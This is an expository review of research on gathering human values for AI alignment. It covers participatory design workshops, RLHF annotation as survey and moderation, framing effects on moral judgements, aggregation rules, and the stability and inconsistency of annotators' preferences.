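A large online process gives each person little chance to question the task. In *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values* (2025), Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues found that small workshops give participants more room to do so. They worked on Aerial, an app for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung condition. The app estimates the risk of a flare-up and recommends what to do. If it sends patients to a doctor too readily, it adds to the pressure on clinics, but if it waits too long, patients may suffer.

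The researchers first spoke to three healthcare professionals and two patients, and used their experiences to write three stories about dilemmas that the app might raise. Three colleagues from the researchers' institute then discussed the stories, but found it hard to name values directly. They mostly gave examples, which the facilitator and researchers translated into terms such as fairness and privacy. This produced ten values, of which the researchers kept three: patient autonomy, patient well-being and pressure on healthcare. They used the medical literature to break each into things the app could in principle measure, such as pain or whether a patient follows her treatment plan.

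A second workshop turned these into requirements for the app. A pharmacist, a children's nurse and a rehabilitation doctor who has COPD chose the three factors they thought most important. They placed the factors on a board, spaced to show how much more one mattered than another. Each factor had a five-level scale, and participants put coloured chips on the levels to show when the app should recommend care at home, medication or a call to a healthcare professional. They then discussed what the app should do when two factors pointed to different advice, and decided it should give the more cautious recommendation.

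Participants changed the agenda in two ways. The researchers' cards included pain but not shortness of breath, which participants considered more relevant to COPD. They wrote it on a blank card, and it became one of their top three. They also refused to let staff shortages limit the care the app recommends, although pressure on healthcare was one of the three values the researchers had brought to the workshop.

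Three people cannot represent everyone with COPD, and Ziegfeld and colleagues present the results only as an illustration of their method. Still, the blank card shows how a process can let people correct its frame. A survey that asked thousands of patients to rank the original cards would have been more representative, but it would have missed shortness of breath.

### RLHF as a survey and as content moderation

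Most annotators are not asked to state their values in their own words. *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) argues that RLHF combines two familiar practices. It resembles survey research because developers collect, filter and combine people's judgements. It also resembles content moderation, the work of deciding what may appear on a platform, because those judgements determine which replies a model will give or suppress.

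Survey research and moderation have conflicting standards for instructions. A survey researcher who tells respondents which answer is good has asked a leading question, but a moderator needs to know which answer is good because her job is to apply a policy consistently. If a developer tells annotators that cautious replies are better and they then choose cautious replies, the developer can cite those choices as evidence that the annotators understood the instruction, but not that people prefer caution.

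D'Alonzo and colleagues examine how developers select and instruct annotators. They find that current RLHF projects fall short as surveys in several ways. For example, it is often unclear which population the annotators represent or whether the questions measure what developers say they measure. They also find that, as a form of moderation, RLHF builds its rules so deeply into a model that outsiders struggle to examine them. Their evidence includes OpenAI's technical reports and product documents since 2017, and they conclude that companies disclose too little for anyone to judge whether their models reflect a range of values.

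This criticism applies to what companies publish, and their private practice may be better or worse. But if nobody outside a company knows who the annotators were or what the company told them, it cannot expect people to accept a rule because the annotators chose it.

### Who sets the frame

A process can treat every participant equally and still favour the organiser. Suppose the hospital is considering three policies: the assistant reads all outside records, only records about physical health, or none. Of its patients, 35% like "all" best and "none" least, and 20% like "none" best and "all" least. The other 45% prefer the physical-health policy, and two thirds of them would choose "all" over "none".

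If the hospital holds a vote, "all" beats "none" by 65% to 35% but loses to "physical health only" by the same margin. Every vote counts equally in both cases, and nobody has to lie or misunderstand the question. A hospital that wants all the records can get that result just by leaving "physical health only" off the ballot.

Organisers can also make choices that suit them during moderation and translation, and these are harder for participants to notice because they happen after people have answered. Organisers can do this without bad intentions. For example, a developer may sincerely think that a proposal is impractical because it would require an expensive change to the product.

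One reply to this objection is to publish the materials. Huang and colleagues released enough for outsiders to trace the seeds into the final constitution and recalculate the scores under another rule. This makes steering easier to detect and therefore riskier. But outsiders can't tell from the published data what people would have proposed after seeing different examples, and most participants will never inspect the files. Publication would help the hospital's patients more if it came before the vote, when they could still ask for the middle option.

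Participants can also help to set the agenda. Polis lets them write statements for others to vote on, and the COPD workshop let them add a card. How much control this gives them depends on what happens to their additions. OpenAI's participants could write new criteria, but other participants never saw these criteria and so could not support them. The hospital could have a group of patients and nurses write the options together and give the group a say in which suggestions the moderators remove.

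A further safeguard is to let people challenge the result. Developers could show participants the final rules, with examples of how the system would apply them, and ask whether these are what they meant. OpenAI recognises that it would need to do this to know whether its proposals were right. In *What Do We Want From AI?*, Nelson proposes more lasting forms of public influence, including a right to have a human review important automated decisions and substantial representation of employees and communities on the boards of AI companies. People with such powers could object to a rule when its effects became clear, even if the original question had misled them.

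Nelson also argues that opinion polls capture only a moment in a changing debate, and that people need time to learn about a technology and discuss it with others. Discussion may or may not make answers less sensitive to framing, but it gives participants a chance to notice a missing option and complain about it.

These safeguards make it harder for an organiser to choose a frame for its own benefit, but they help less when nobody has done so. Suppose patients and nurses write two equivalent questions together, and a majority lets the assistant read outside records under one wording but not the other. A supporter of participation could say that either vote would be legitimate, as long as the group picked the question before seeing the answers. Patients might disagree if they learned that the other wording would have reversed the result. The hospital could show them both results and ask again,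 but if they remained divided, someone would still have to decide how the assistant should work and explain the decision to them.

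## The view that answers can inform AI behaviour but not settle it

If the hospital tells its patients that 55% of them voted to let the assistant read outside records, it has explained where the rule came from but not why the rule is a good one. Some philosophers and AI researchers think someone must always give that second explanation, and that people's answers are only part of the evidence for it. Most respondents in Freedman and colleagues' kidney survey rejected race as a criterion. If most had accepted it, few people would conclude that the exchange ought to rank patients by race.

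What people think does not by itself imply what anyone ought to do. To conclude that the assistant should do something because most patients want it, the hospital needs a further premise, such as that patients are the best judges of the matter or that they have a right to decide it. Such premises hold for some questions but not others. A patient probably knows best how much she minds a stranger reading her psychiatric notes. She is less able to judge how many strokes the assistant will miss without them, and her vote alone probably cannot justify making someone else wait longer.

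Framing effects make it harder to ignore the gap between what stakeholders answer and how an AI should behave. If two equivalent wordings produce opposite majorities, anyone who thinks majority opinion settles the question has to say which majority counts.

### An argument from unreliable judgements

Sinnott-Armstrong (2008), in *Framing Moral Intuitions*, turned this worry into a general argument about moral judgement. Many of the experiments it draws on use the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workmen unless someone pulls a lever that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one. People are more likely to approve of pulling the lever when the question is worded as saving the five than when it is worded as killing the one, although they know in both cases that five will live and one will die.

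1. If people form a moral judgement in circumstances that make such judgements unreliable, and they ought to know this, they need independent support before they rely on it.
2. Moral judgements that are subject to framing effects are unreliable in those circumstances.
3. Framing affects moral judgements in many circumstances.
4. People ought to know that it does.
5. So in those circumstances, people should not rely on their moral judgements without independent support.

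The second step works because the two answers contradict each other. Pulling the lever is the same act under both descriptions, so it cannot be wrong under one and acceptable under the other. A person who would give both answers must be wrong about one of them, even if nobody can tell which.

Good evidence supports the third step. In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) pooled 146 experiments and found an effect that shrank but did not vanish when they corrected for journals' preference for striking results. The Experimental Philosophy Blog contrasts the solid record of framing research with the failed replications of many priming studies, which had once seemed to show the same instability in judgement.

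Sinnott-Armstrong was attacking moral intuitionism, the theory that some moral judgements are justified without any supporting argument. On his argument, a frame-dependent judgement may still be true, but we need a reason to believe it. A hospital could accept this and still survey its patients, as long as it also looked for support for the result outside the survey.

### How often the frame decides the answer

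Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replies that the second step is too hasty. Few beliefs come from a perfectly reliable source, and even eyesight is sometimes wrong. A framing effect undermines a judgement only if it is likely enough to determine what the person concludes, so the size of the effect matters.

Demaree-Cotton estimated that likelihood from published experiments. In one, Nick sells Kathy a car and lies about a defect. People judged his behaviour in versions where the two were strangers, acquaintances and friends. When the strangers version came first, 88% rated the lie as worse between friends than between strangers, compared with 66% when the friends version came first. The difference is 22 percentage points, so she infers that the order determined 22% of the judgements and that the other 78% would have been the same either way.

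In the experiments that found a significant effect, an average of 80% of judgements stayed the same. The share fell below 70% for only four of the 30 effects, and Demaree-Cotton has doubts about all four. Three came from a study with 25 people in each group, and the fourth compared a story about "Jim" with one about "you", which may change the moral facts. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a 45% chance of error is enough to defeat a belief's justification. Demaree-Cotton thinks 80% is good enough for at least provisional trust, though she admits her intuition about this is not strong.

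McDonald and colleagues dispute the inference from groups to individuals. Her figures hold only if nobody moves against the frame, as Goldin and Reck assume. Without that assumption, the order could have determined anywhere from 22% to 46% of the judgements in the car experiment. Experiments that give the same people both versions can narrow such a range. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, conclude from one such experiment that the case against some moral judgements is stronger than before.

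A judgement that stays the same under both wordings can still be wrong. Suppose the frame determines 20% of answers to a yes-or-no question, and the hospital is equally likely to have picked either wording. Each frame-dependent person is wrong under one of the two, so framing makes about 10% of the answers wrong on average. Framing alone would have to determine 90% of answers to reach Sinnott-Armstrong's 45%. But the total would also reach 45% if the people whose answers never change were wrong 44% of the time. Framing experiments cannot measure errors in those unchanged answers, so they set a minimum for the total error rate but no maximum.

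Demaree-Cotton argues persuasively against the claim that framing discredits moral judgement in general. She points out that most of the experiments use strange dilemmas, and that framing has less influence where people hold strong attitudes or have a personal stake. Framing also has little effect on some dilemmas. For example, people's views on pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley hardly changed with the order in which the cases were presented.

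Demaree-Cotton's figures are less reassuring for someone designing an AI system. Questions about triage software and outside records are closer to the strange dilemmas than to everyday morality. She also left out studies that asked people to choose an option or state a preference, because those are not strictly moral judgements. Most AI developers collect choices and preferences, and she notes that questions asking for these seem to produce larger framing effects. Real questions may also contain several frames. If three frames each had an independent 20% chance of determining an answer, about 49% of answers would be determined by at least one of them, though she knew of no research on how frames combine.

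A designer who turns a majority view into a rule also needs to know whether the framing effect is larger than the margin, which the error rate debated by philosophers doesn't show. One of the smaller effects in Demaree-Cotton's survey concerns the doctrine of double effect, the principle that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. In an earlier experiment by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing the cases in one order and 46% after seeing them in the other. By Demaree-Cotton's method, 84% of these judgements were unchanged, but a majority endorsed it in only one of the two orders.

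In *Reliable but not home free?*, Andow adds that a frame can change how strongly people hold a view without changing the view itself. This would matter if a hospital wanted to turn strength of feeling into numerical weights.

How much unreliability the hospital should accept depends on what is at stake, as McDonald and colleagues say of moral judgement generally. It could let a majority that depends on the question's wording choose the assistant's greeting, but it should want more evidence before letting such a majority decide who can read psychiatric notes.

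### Where independent support could come from

Any reason the hospital gives will rest partly on other moral judgements, which may also depend on framing. A critic could fairly ask why those judgements deserve more trust than the survey.

Some of the support can be factual. The hospital could run the assistant on last year's cases with and without outside records. The case for reading those records against patients' wishes would be weak if they helped the assistant catch one more emergency in every 10,000 visits, and much stronger if they helped it catch 50 more. The wording of a survey would not change that result. The hospital would still need to judge how many emergencies justify the intrusion, but it would know the trade-off, and it could check whether its staff and patients reached the same conclusion when the trade-off was described in several ways.

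### What three groups wanted from AI

Surveys can be very informative even to people who think surveys settle nothing. Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, compared answers from three groups in the United States. After removing people who failed attention checks, they had 516 people in a sample matched to the census, 607 crowdworkers from an online task platform and 140 AI practitioners.

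Participants first picked the five most important of 12 values, which the researchers had drawn mainly from published ethics guidelines. Next, they rated how important values such as privacy, fairness and performance were for four systems. These systems predicted disease for a clinic, predicted loan repayment for a bank, matched advertisements to viewers and recommended films. Finally, they said what developers should do when two values conflicted. The researchers randomised the order of the scenarios, values and conflicts.

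76% of the census-matched sample put safety among their top five values, and more than 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often, and fairness, dignity, inclusiveness and solidarity more often. They also rated the values as less important on average when judging specific systems.

Most people in each group put safety ahead of both autonomy and transparency, and privacy ahead of performance. The groups disagreed most over fairness and performance, where the census-matched sample split almost evenly and practitioners leaned further towards fairness. Across the three groups combined, people favoured performance for the clinic and the film service, but fairness for the bank and the advertiser.

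About 52% of the practitioners described themselves as liberal, compared with 26% of the census-matched sample of the public, and the researchers estimate that this political gap explains roughly 27% of the difference in how the groups valued fairness. The practitioners were volunteers, mostly from an open call on Twitter, so they may not be typical of their profession.

Every group preferred privacy to performance in every scenario, including the medical one, but this does not settle the hospital's question. Respondents learned only that collecting less sensitive data "may make the system's predictions less accurate", not how much less accurate. A person could sensibly accept one missed diagnosis in 10,000 for the sake of privacy but not 100.

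Jakesch and colleagues don't think even a clear consensus would be enough to justify a requirement. They write that opinion research "can inform ethical decision-making, but cannot replace sound ethical reasoning". They suggest that guidelines could ask practitioners to justify any choice that goes against a widely held preference. Under such a guideline, the hospital could still let the assistant read outside records, but it would have to explain that choice to its patients. If there was a majority under only one of two equivalent wordings, it would be hard to say which choice needed the explanation.

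### How averaging can silence a minority

Even perfectly stable answers have to be combined by some rule, and the answers do not supply one. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines a rule that Noothigattu and colleagues proposed for the Moral Machine, an online study in which millions of people chose between two outcomes of a self-driving car crash. Noothigattu and colleagues used each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to features such as the number of pedestrians killed, then averaged the weights across everyone. In a dilemma, the car would score each outcome by multiplying its features by their average weights and adding the results, then pick the outcome with the higher score.

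In a small version of this, the hospital's assistant has ten settings, one for each kind of outside record. Seventy of 100 patients want it to read more records, and their choices give "reads this record" a weight of +1. The other 30 want it to read fewer, which gives a weight of −1. The average is

(70 × 1 + 30 × (−1)) / 100 = +0.4.

Reading a record therefore always scores higher than leaving it unread, so the assistant reads all ten kinds. The 30 patients' answers changed the average but not what the assistant did. Without their answers, the average would have been +1 and the assistant would have read the same ten kinds.

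The same rule makes the outcome sensitive to framing. If a different wording turned 19 of the 70 against reading records, the average would fall to +0.02 and the assistant's behaviour would not change. With 21, the average would be −0.02 and the assistant would read no outside records. A net shift of 20 in 100, the average shift in Demaree-Cotton's survey, would bring the two sides level.

Minorities do better when they partly agree with the majority. Feffer and colleagues treat each group's weights as an arrow. The angle between two arrows is 0° if the groups weigh everything in the same proportions and 180° if each wants exactly what the other opposes. Assuming that everyone in a group has the same weights, that both arrows are equally long and that dilemmas of every kind are equally likely, the minority's share of the disputed cases is

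(angle between the average and the majority) / (angle between the minority and the majority).

For a minority that makes up 30% of the population, the formula gives these results.

| Angle between the groups | Disputed cases the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 60° | 28% |
| 90° | 26% |
| 120° | 21% |
| 150° | 13% |
| 180° | 0% |

The minority always wins less than its 30% share, and it wins least when the disagreement is deepest. Feffer and colleagues also show that if people exaggerate, the majority can always report weights that pull the average back to what it really wants. The majority therefore wins every dispute whenever the two sides reach a stable outcome. Real groups are not uniform, but the researchers assumed they were to keep the analysis clear, and they argue that the problems would remain without this assumption.

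Taking the median of each weight instead removes the incentive to lie, but in the two-group model the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Choosing one person at random and following her preferences would give the minority its proportional share and also reward honesty, but it leaves a serious decision to luck and ignores everyone else.

Each rule reflects a view about what a majority owes a minority. The hospital could ask its patients which rule they prefer, but it would then need a rule for counting those answers. It can avoid the problem on some matters by letting each patient decide, as with her own records, but not on the order of the queue, which all patients share. Feffer and colleagues conclude that better voting rules alone will not reconcile conflicting values, and that people may also need ways to debate those values.

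### Role standards in place of preferences

Measuring and averaging preferences more carefully would not help if preferences were the wrong target. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that they are, because a preference for one option over another leaves out much of the meaning of the values behind it. They also argue that some values may not be comparable on a common scale, and that the standard theory of rational choice provides no test of which preferences are acceptable. Someone who always wanted patients of one race to wait longer could still meet the theory's consistency requirements.

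They would instead align an AI system with normative standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on. The hospital's assistant does part of a triage nurse's job, so its standards might include seeing the sickest patients first and looking only at records that the case requires. Patients could dislike an outcome and still recognise that the assistant did its job properly.

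Standards like these are probably less sensitive to the wording of any one survey, because nurses and patients have argued over them for years and can explain their purpose. Framing can still affect them. People may agree on "records that the case requires" because they read "requires" differently, and somebody still has to choose the wording. The approach also gives less guidance for a general-purpose chatbot, which may switch between acting as a tutor, a secretary and a confidant, and has no profession's history to draw on.

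### Are experts any less affected?

If answers from the public can't settle how a system should behave, one option is to leave the decision to people trained to think about ethics. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested whether such training protects people from framing effects. They compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, with 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects.

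The philosophers and other academics all answered two problems modelled on Tversky and Kahneman's, one about a disease and one about a nuclear accident. One problem described outcomes as people saved and the other as people dying. On the first problem they saw, 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble when the options mentioned deaths and 32% when the options mentioned lives saved. For the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. The philosophers' gap was slightly larger, but the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

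About 62% of the philosophers said they already knew about framing effects or loss aversion (people's tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains). The researchers told half of all participants to consider other ways of describing each case and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took much longer to answer, but the framing effect was no smaller. It was also not detectably smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on framing or said they had held a stable opinion beforehand.

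The order of the scenarios also affected answers. Participants rated pulling the lever in the trolley problem and pushing or dropping a person into the trolley's path. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two acts the same when they saw the lever case first, compared with 56% when they saw it second.

Some of these answers may have been reasonable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman note that a reader might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the certain option more attractive. But then the same wording should have had the same effect in the second problem. Instead, people's choices there moved towards the ones they would have made under the opposite wording, apparently because the first frame carried over.

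Framing had mixed effects on philosophers' support for general principles. In the earlier experiment, the order of the cases shifted their support for the doctrine of double effect, but here support was 59% in one order and 62% in the other, a difference well within chance. Their views on another principle, about harming someone face to face, did depend on which cases they had seen. These results are too mixed to show that a committee writing principles for an AI system is less susceptible to framing than annotators judging single replies.

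The participants answered invented cases alone, in a minute or two each. The experiment did not test deliberation by groups such as hospital ethics committees, which have weeks, real data and members who disagree. Its result is still evidence against treating an expert's immediate verdict as the independent support that Sinnott-Armstrong asks for. Developers have no obvious advantage either, and if Jakesch and colleagues' volunteers are representative, developers' priorities also differ from the public's.

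A decision-maker could also use "ethical reasoning" as an excuse to ignore inconvenient answers. The hospital wants the assistant to be accurate, and it could always find some reason to discount a vote for privacy. To guard against this, it can give reasons that others can test. If it says that outside records helped the assistant catch 50 more emergencies per 10,000 visits, a patient group can ask for the data and argue that 50 is too few. The group can do little with a statement that the hospital's ethics committee found the policy acceptable, except ask how the question was worded.

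## Whether people answer the same way twice, and what a trained system inherits

The hospital can't attribute a change in people's answers to its wording until it knows how much the answers would have changed anyway. Researchers have measured this for moral choices and for ratings used to train chatbots, and they have begun to test how such changes affect a model trained on the answers.

### The same kidney choices in ten sessions

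In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) ran two studies in which people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of fictional kidney patients and decided which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. Six of the pairs appeared in every session. To make these harder to recognise, the researchers randomly swapped the patients' positions on the screen and shuffled the order of their characteristics.

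Three of the repeated pairs were designed to be easy and three to divide people. In one easy pair from the second study, Patient A would gain 20 years of life, supported two elderly dependents and had waited five years, while Patient B would gain 5 years, had no dependents and had waited three years. Over 99% of answers favoured A. In one of the hard pairs, A would gain 10 years, had one dependent and had waited five years, while B would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three years. For that pair, 53% of answers favoured A.

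The researchers measured response stability as the percentage of showings in which a person chose the patient they favoured overall. Someone who chose patient A in 8 of 10 showings was 80% stable. The lowest possible score is 50%, but someone who decided 20 showings by coin toss would score about 59% on average, because one patient would usually come up more often by chance.

| Repeated pairs | First study (19 people) | Second study (52 people) |
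|---|---|---|
| Designed to be easy | 99.0% to 99.5% | 99.0% to 99.6% |
| Designed to be controversial | 89.7% to 95.3% | 85.8% to 87.9% |

Two of the supposedly controversial pairs in the first study did not divide people much, so the second study is the better test. Only 5 of its 52 participants answered all six pairs the same way every time. Accidental choices are unlikely to explain the inconsistency, because the software asked people to confirm each choice and they went back less than 2% of the time.

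A person who picks her usual patient 86% of the time will give conflicting answers on two occasions about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). The average conflict rate was lower because some participants never wavered. The reported averages and spreads suggest that two answers to the same controversial pair conflicted about 17% to 20% of the time. If the hospital's question were as hard, roughly one person in five might answer it differently the second time, even with identical wording.

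Many people dropped out before giving all 600 answers. In the first study, 17 of the 30 recruits finished, and in the second, 29 of the 82 did. The researchers analysed everyone who gave at least 300 answers. If the people who stayed were unusually careful, the results understate how much others waver. But answering hundreds of similar questions may have made them less careful than they would be in a short survey. Most participants were in the United States, and none had a stake in the outcome, so doctors or kidney patients might be more consistent or less.

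Boerstler and colleagues report that in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's 2023 study of sacrificial dilemmas, such as the trolley problem, 8% to 20% of participants switched between saying that someone should make the sacrifice and saying that they should not. Because this figure counts people, the closest kidney figure is the 17% to 20% of answer pairs that conflicted. The tasks also differ, because people decide whether to act at all in a trolley problem but which of two people to help in a kidney choice. The similar results suggest that wavering is not specific to either task.

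### Why people waver

Boerstler and colleagues tested three possible causes, one of which was haste. When they left out answers given in under three, six or nine seconds, average stability in the second study stayed between 92% and 93%. On the controversial pairs, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. For the pair that split 53 to 47, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual ones. A hospital that discarded quick answers would therefore probably not remove much of the inconsistency.

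The number of characteristics people had to compare did not explain much either. The easy pair described above differed on all five characteristics, as did all three controversial pairs, yet people's answers on the easy pair were 99% stable. Each study repeated only six pairs, which is too few to rule out a smaller effect.

The best-supported explanation was that people waver when the options seem almost equally good. The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model to estimate how much weight each person gave each characteristic, then added up the weights to score each patient. On the controversial pairs, people whose scores for the two patients were further apart gave more stable answers (rank correlation 0.54).

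This correlation may be partly circular. The researchers estimated the weights from all of a person's answers, including those to the repeated pairs, which made up a fifth of the questions in the second study. If someone kept switching between two patients, that alone would pull the patients' estimated scores together. A larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?*, estimated the weights only from pairs that did not repeat and still found that people wavered more on close choices.

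Close choices are also the ones a developer most needs. If nearly everyone prefers Patient A, the answers show little about how a respondent weighs years of life against time on the waiting list. Her answers to close pairs would show more, but she is most likely to change those. She may also think the two patients equally deserving, so that alternating between them is consistent with her values, though the researchers point out that the patients themselves care who gets the kidney.

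### A separate model for every session

The repeated pairs made up only part of each session. To use the other answers as well, Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate statistical model on each person's answers in each session and used each model to predict the choice for every possible pair of patients. If a person's priorities had stayed the same, the models for that person should have agreed closely.

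They would not have agreed perfectly, because 60 answers are too few to determine anyone's priorities exactly. As a baseline, the researchers therefore invented a person who always followed one rule. In the second study, the rule was to favour whoever had waited longer, then break ties by dependents, and so on. They applied this rule to the same scenarios and trained models on the results in the same way.

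| Average agreement between models | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Invented, perfectly consistent person, different sessions | 88.3% | 88.6% |
| Different people, all sessions combined | 75.2% | 73.4% |

Even the perfectly consistent person's models disagreed on 11% to 12% of pairs. The small amount of data could therefore explain more than half of the roughly 20% disagreement between a real person's models. The remaining 7 to 9 percentage points are evidence that people's priorities, or the way they applied them, varied between sessions. With a simpler type of model, this remainder was 5.5 to 6.6 points. These figures are approximate, since a different consistent rule might be easier or harder for models to learn.

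The researchers were surprised that models trained on different sessions from the same person agreed only 5 to 6 points more than models of different people. This gap probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers. The models used to compare a person with themselves each learned from one session, while the models used to compare different people learned from all of each person's sessions. The extra data reduced random disagreement between the models of different people.

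### When wavering is a change of mind

Most of the same team ran the follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* They analysed 404 of the 1,410 participants, all of whom had completed at least three sessions. Only 132 people completed all five. Across the repeated pairs, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average. They were most consistent when seven of the eight characteristics favoured the same patient.

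Some of this looks like gradual change. The longer the time between two sessions, the less a person's models for those sessions agreed, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). Purely random mistakes would have made sessions a day apart disagree as much as sessions a week apart. The steadiest participants also came to rely more on whichever characteristic mattered most to them. They may have been working out what they really thought, or been tired and looking for a shortcut. The choices alone cannot show which. A developer would want to keep the later answers in the first case and the earlier ones in the second.

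The researchers then trained models to predict people's choices. Models trained on a single person's data had error rates about 16 percentage points higher for the least steady group than for the steadiest. For a language model trained on everyone's answers, the difference was about 5 points.

Part of that difference is unavoidable. If a nurse picks her usual patient 80% of the time, a model that has learned her usual choice perfectly will still be wrong about 20% of her answers. So the higher error rate doesn't show that a model has learned the wrong priorities. But in three of four tests, models for the least steady group also became clearly less accurate as more questions passed since training. A constant rate of random mistakes would not produce that decline. A hospital that trained its assistant once might therefore find it increasingly out of date for some people.

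### Inconsistent ratings in chatbot data

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two datasets that are closer to most chatbot training than kidney allocation is. One was PRISM, the international survey whose free-text answers Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale coded. It also includes people's ratings of chatbot replies. The other was PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated how harmful it would be to answer various requests, on a scale from 0 to 100.

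The researchers used software to find similar prompts that the same person had rated, because neither dataset was designed to repeat questions. They called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the two differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 20% of the PRISM pairs and 36% of the PluriHarms pairs.

PRISM's 20% figure is hard to interpret. An appendix gives 55% at the same similarity threshold, from a much larger set of pairs. Also, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs behind the 20% figure involved identical prompts and practically identical replies. In the other pairs, the annotator may have had a good reason to rate one reply higher.

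The researchers narrowed these down to 44 cases in which the prompt, the reply and the chatbot were all the same. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. All 44 cases were already known to be inconsistent, so these counts do not mean that 57% of all PRISM ratings are non-attitudes. Even an identical exchange may deserve different ratings at different points in a conversation.

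In PluriHarms, the researchers found three pairs of requests that they judged to be equivalent apart from their wording.

| Subject of the two requests | Average harm ratings | Annotators whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| How to reverse-engineer an app to find its weaknesses | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| How to override a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

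The last two rows show that individual inconsistency is a poor guide to its effect on a trained system. In both rows, about the same share of annotators gave the two requests very different ratings. For the app, the changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, so a system trained on average ratings would treat the two requests alike. For the reactor, the changes left a 15-point difference between the averages, which such a system could learn.

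Some of that difference may be reasonable. One reactor request is for a way to increase reactivity quickly while ignoring alarms. The other is for a way to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown, and a reader might think maximising power output is a legitimate goal. A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and three pairs are too few to show how often wording shifts an average.

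### Whose views the filter removed

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This does not show that unreliable answers had been corrupting the results, because the filter used a different measure of inconsistency.

The researchers sorted the requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy. For each annotator, they measured how widely her ratings varied within a theme, then compared this with the variation among the same number of her ratings picked at random:

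inconsistency ratio = variance within the theme / expected variance in a random set of her ratings.

A ratio near 1 means her ratings for the theme varied about as much as her ratings in general. The researchers took this as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

Suppose two annotators each rate five requests about self-harm, and each annotator's ratings have an overall variance of 1,000. The first gives 85, 90, 90, 95 and 100. The variance of these ratings is 26, so her ratio is about 0.03. The second gives 10, 30, 55, 80 and 95, for a variance of 974 and a ratio of about 0.97. By this measure, the second annotator is far less consistent, but she may be distinguishing between someone asking how to avoid an injury and someone asking how to cause one, and she might give exactly the same ratings next week.

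Her average rating is also lower, at 54 compared with 92. In the real data, annotators in the more consistent half also rated requests about 13 points more harmful than the other half did, and the correlation between the inconsistency ratio and average harm rating was −0.65. Removing people with high ratios therefore removed many of the more permissive raters.

Dropping the less consistent annotators can easily reverse a majority. If 27 of the 50 most consistent annotators and 20 of the other 50 call a request harmful, it has 47 votes out of 100 and counts as harmless. If the developer drops the second group, the request has 27 votes out of 50 and counts as harmful, even though nobody has changed their rating.

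The researchers simulated small panels by drawing five annotators at a time. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, the majority verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. They do not show how these counts produce the figure of 18.6%. It would also help to know how many verdicts change when a random half of the annotators is removed, since a smaller pool alone will reverse some close votes.

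Age, sex, race, income, politics and other traits explained very little of the differences in inconsistency. The filter may therefore have left the demographic mix roughly as it was, but it changed the balance of opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the link with permissiveness as evidence that inconsistency biases the results. It could equally mean that their measure gives worse consistency scores to people who see some requests on a sensitive subject as harmless. A developer would have to ask the same people the same questions again to find out which explanation is right. The researchers also leave open whether their filter would improve a reward model.

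The hospital could make the same mistake. A patient who would share blood tests but not psychiatric notes will answer questions about sharing records differently depending on the record. If the hospital discarded her as inconsistent, it would lose someone with a precise view and give more weight to people who want to share everything or nothing.

### Secretly swapped choices

Wenbin Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* tested whether annotators would notice if someone changed their answers. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies from a public dataset that Anthropic collected for RLHF. After half of the comparisons, they were shown one reply under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked to explain their choice. Four times per person, it was the reply they had rejected.

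Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. The explanations they wrote were more varied.

| What the explanation matched | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| It pointed out that this was not the chosen reply | 9% |
| The reply the person had really chosen | 34.5% |
| The reply the page displayed | 21% |
| Neither in particular, such as "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |

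One participant had chosen a reply that linked the name "morning star" for Lucifer to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other reply in its place, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. But more explanations matched the original choice than the substitute. The people who gave them seem to have partly remembered what they had liked, even though they did not object. Language models sorted the explanations into categories and people checked the results, but deciding whether an explanation is vague or matches a reply is partly a matter of judgement.

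The 91% is the rate at which people failed to object, which doesn't show that they had no preference. A participant may forget which of two unfamiliar texts she picked, trust the page more than her memory, or notice the swap and decide not to mention it. Nine participants never objected during the task but described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards. A nurse who chose the private assistant for a good reason might also overlook a mistake in the hospital's record of her choice.

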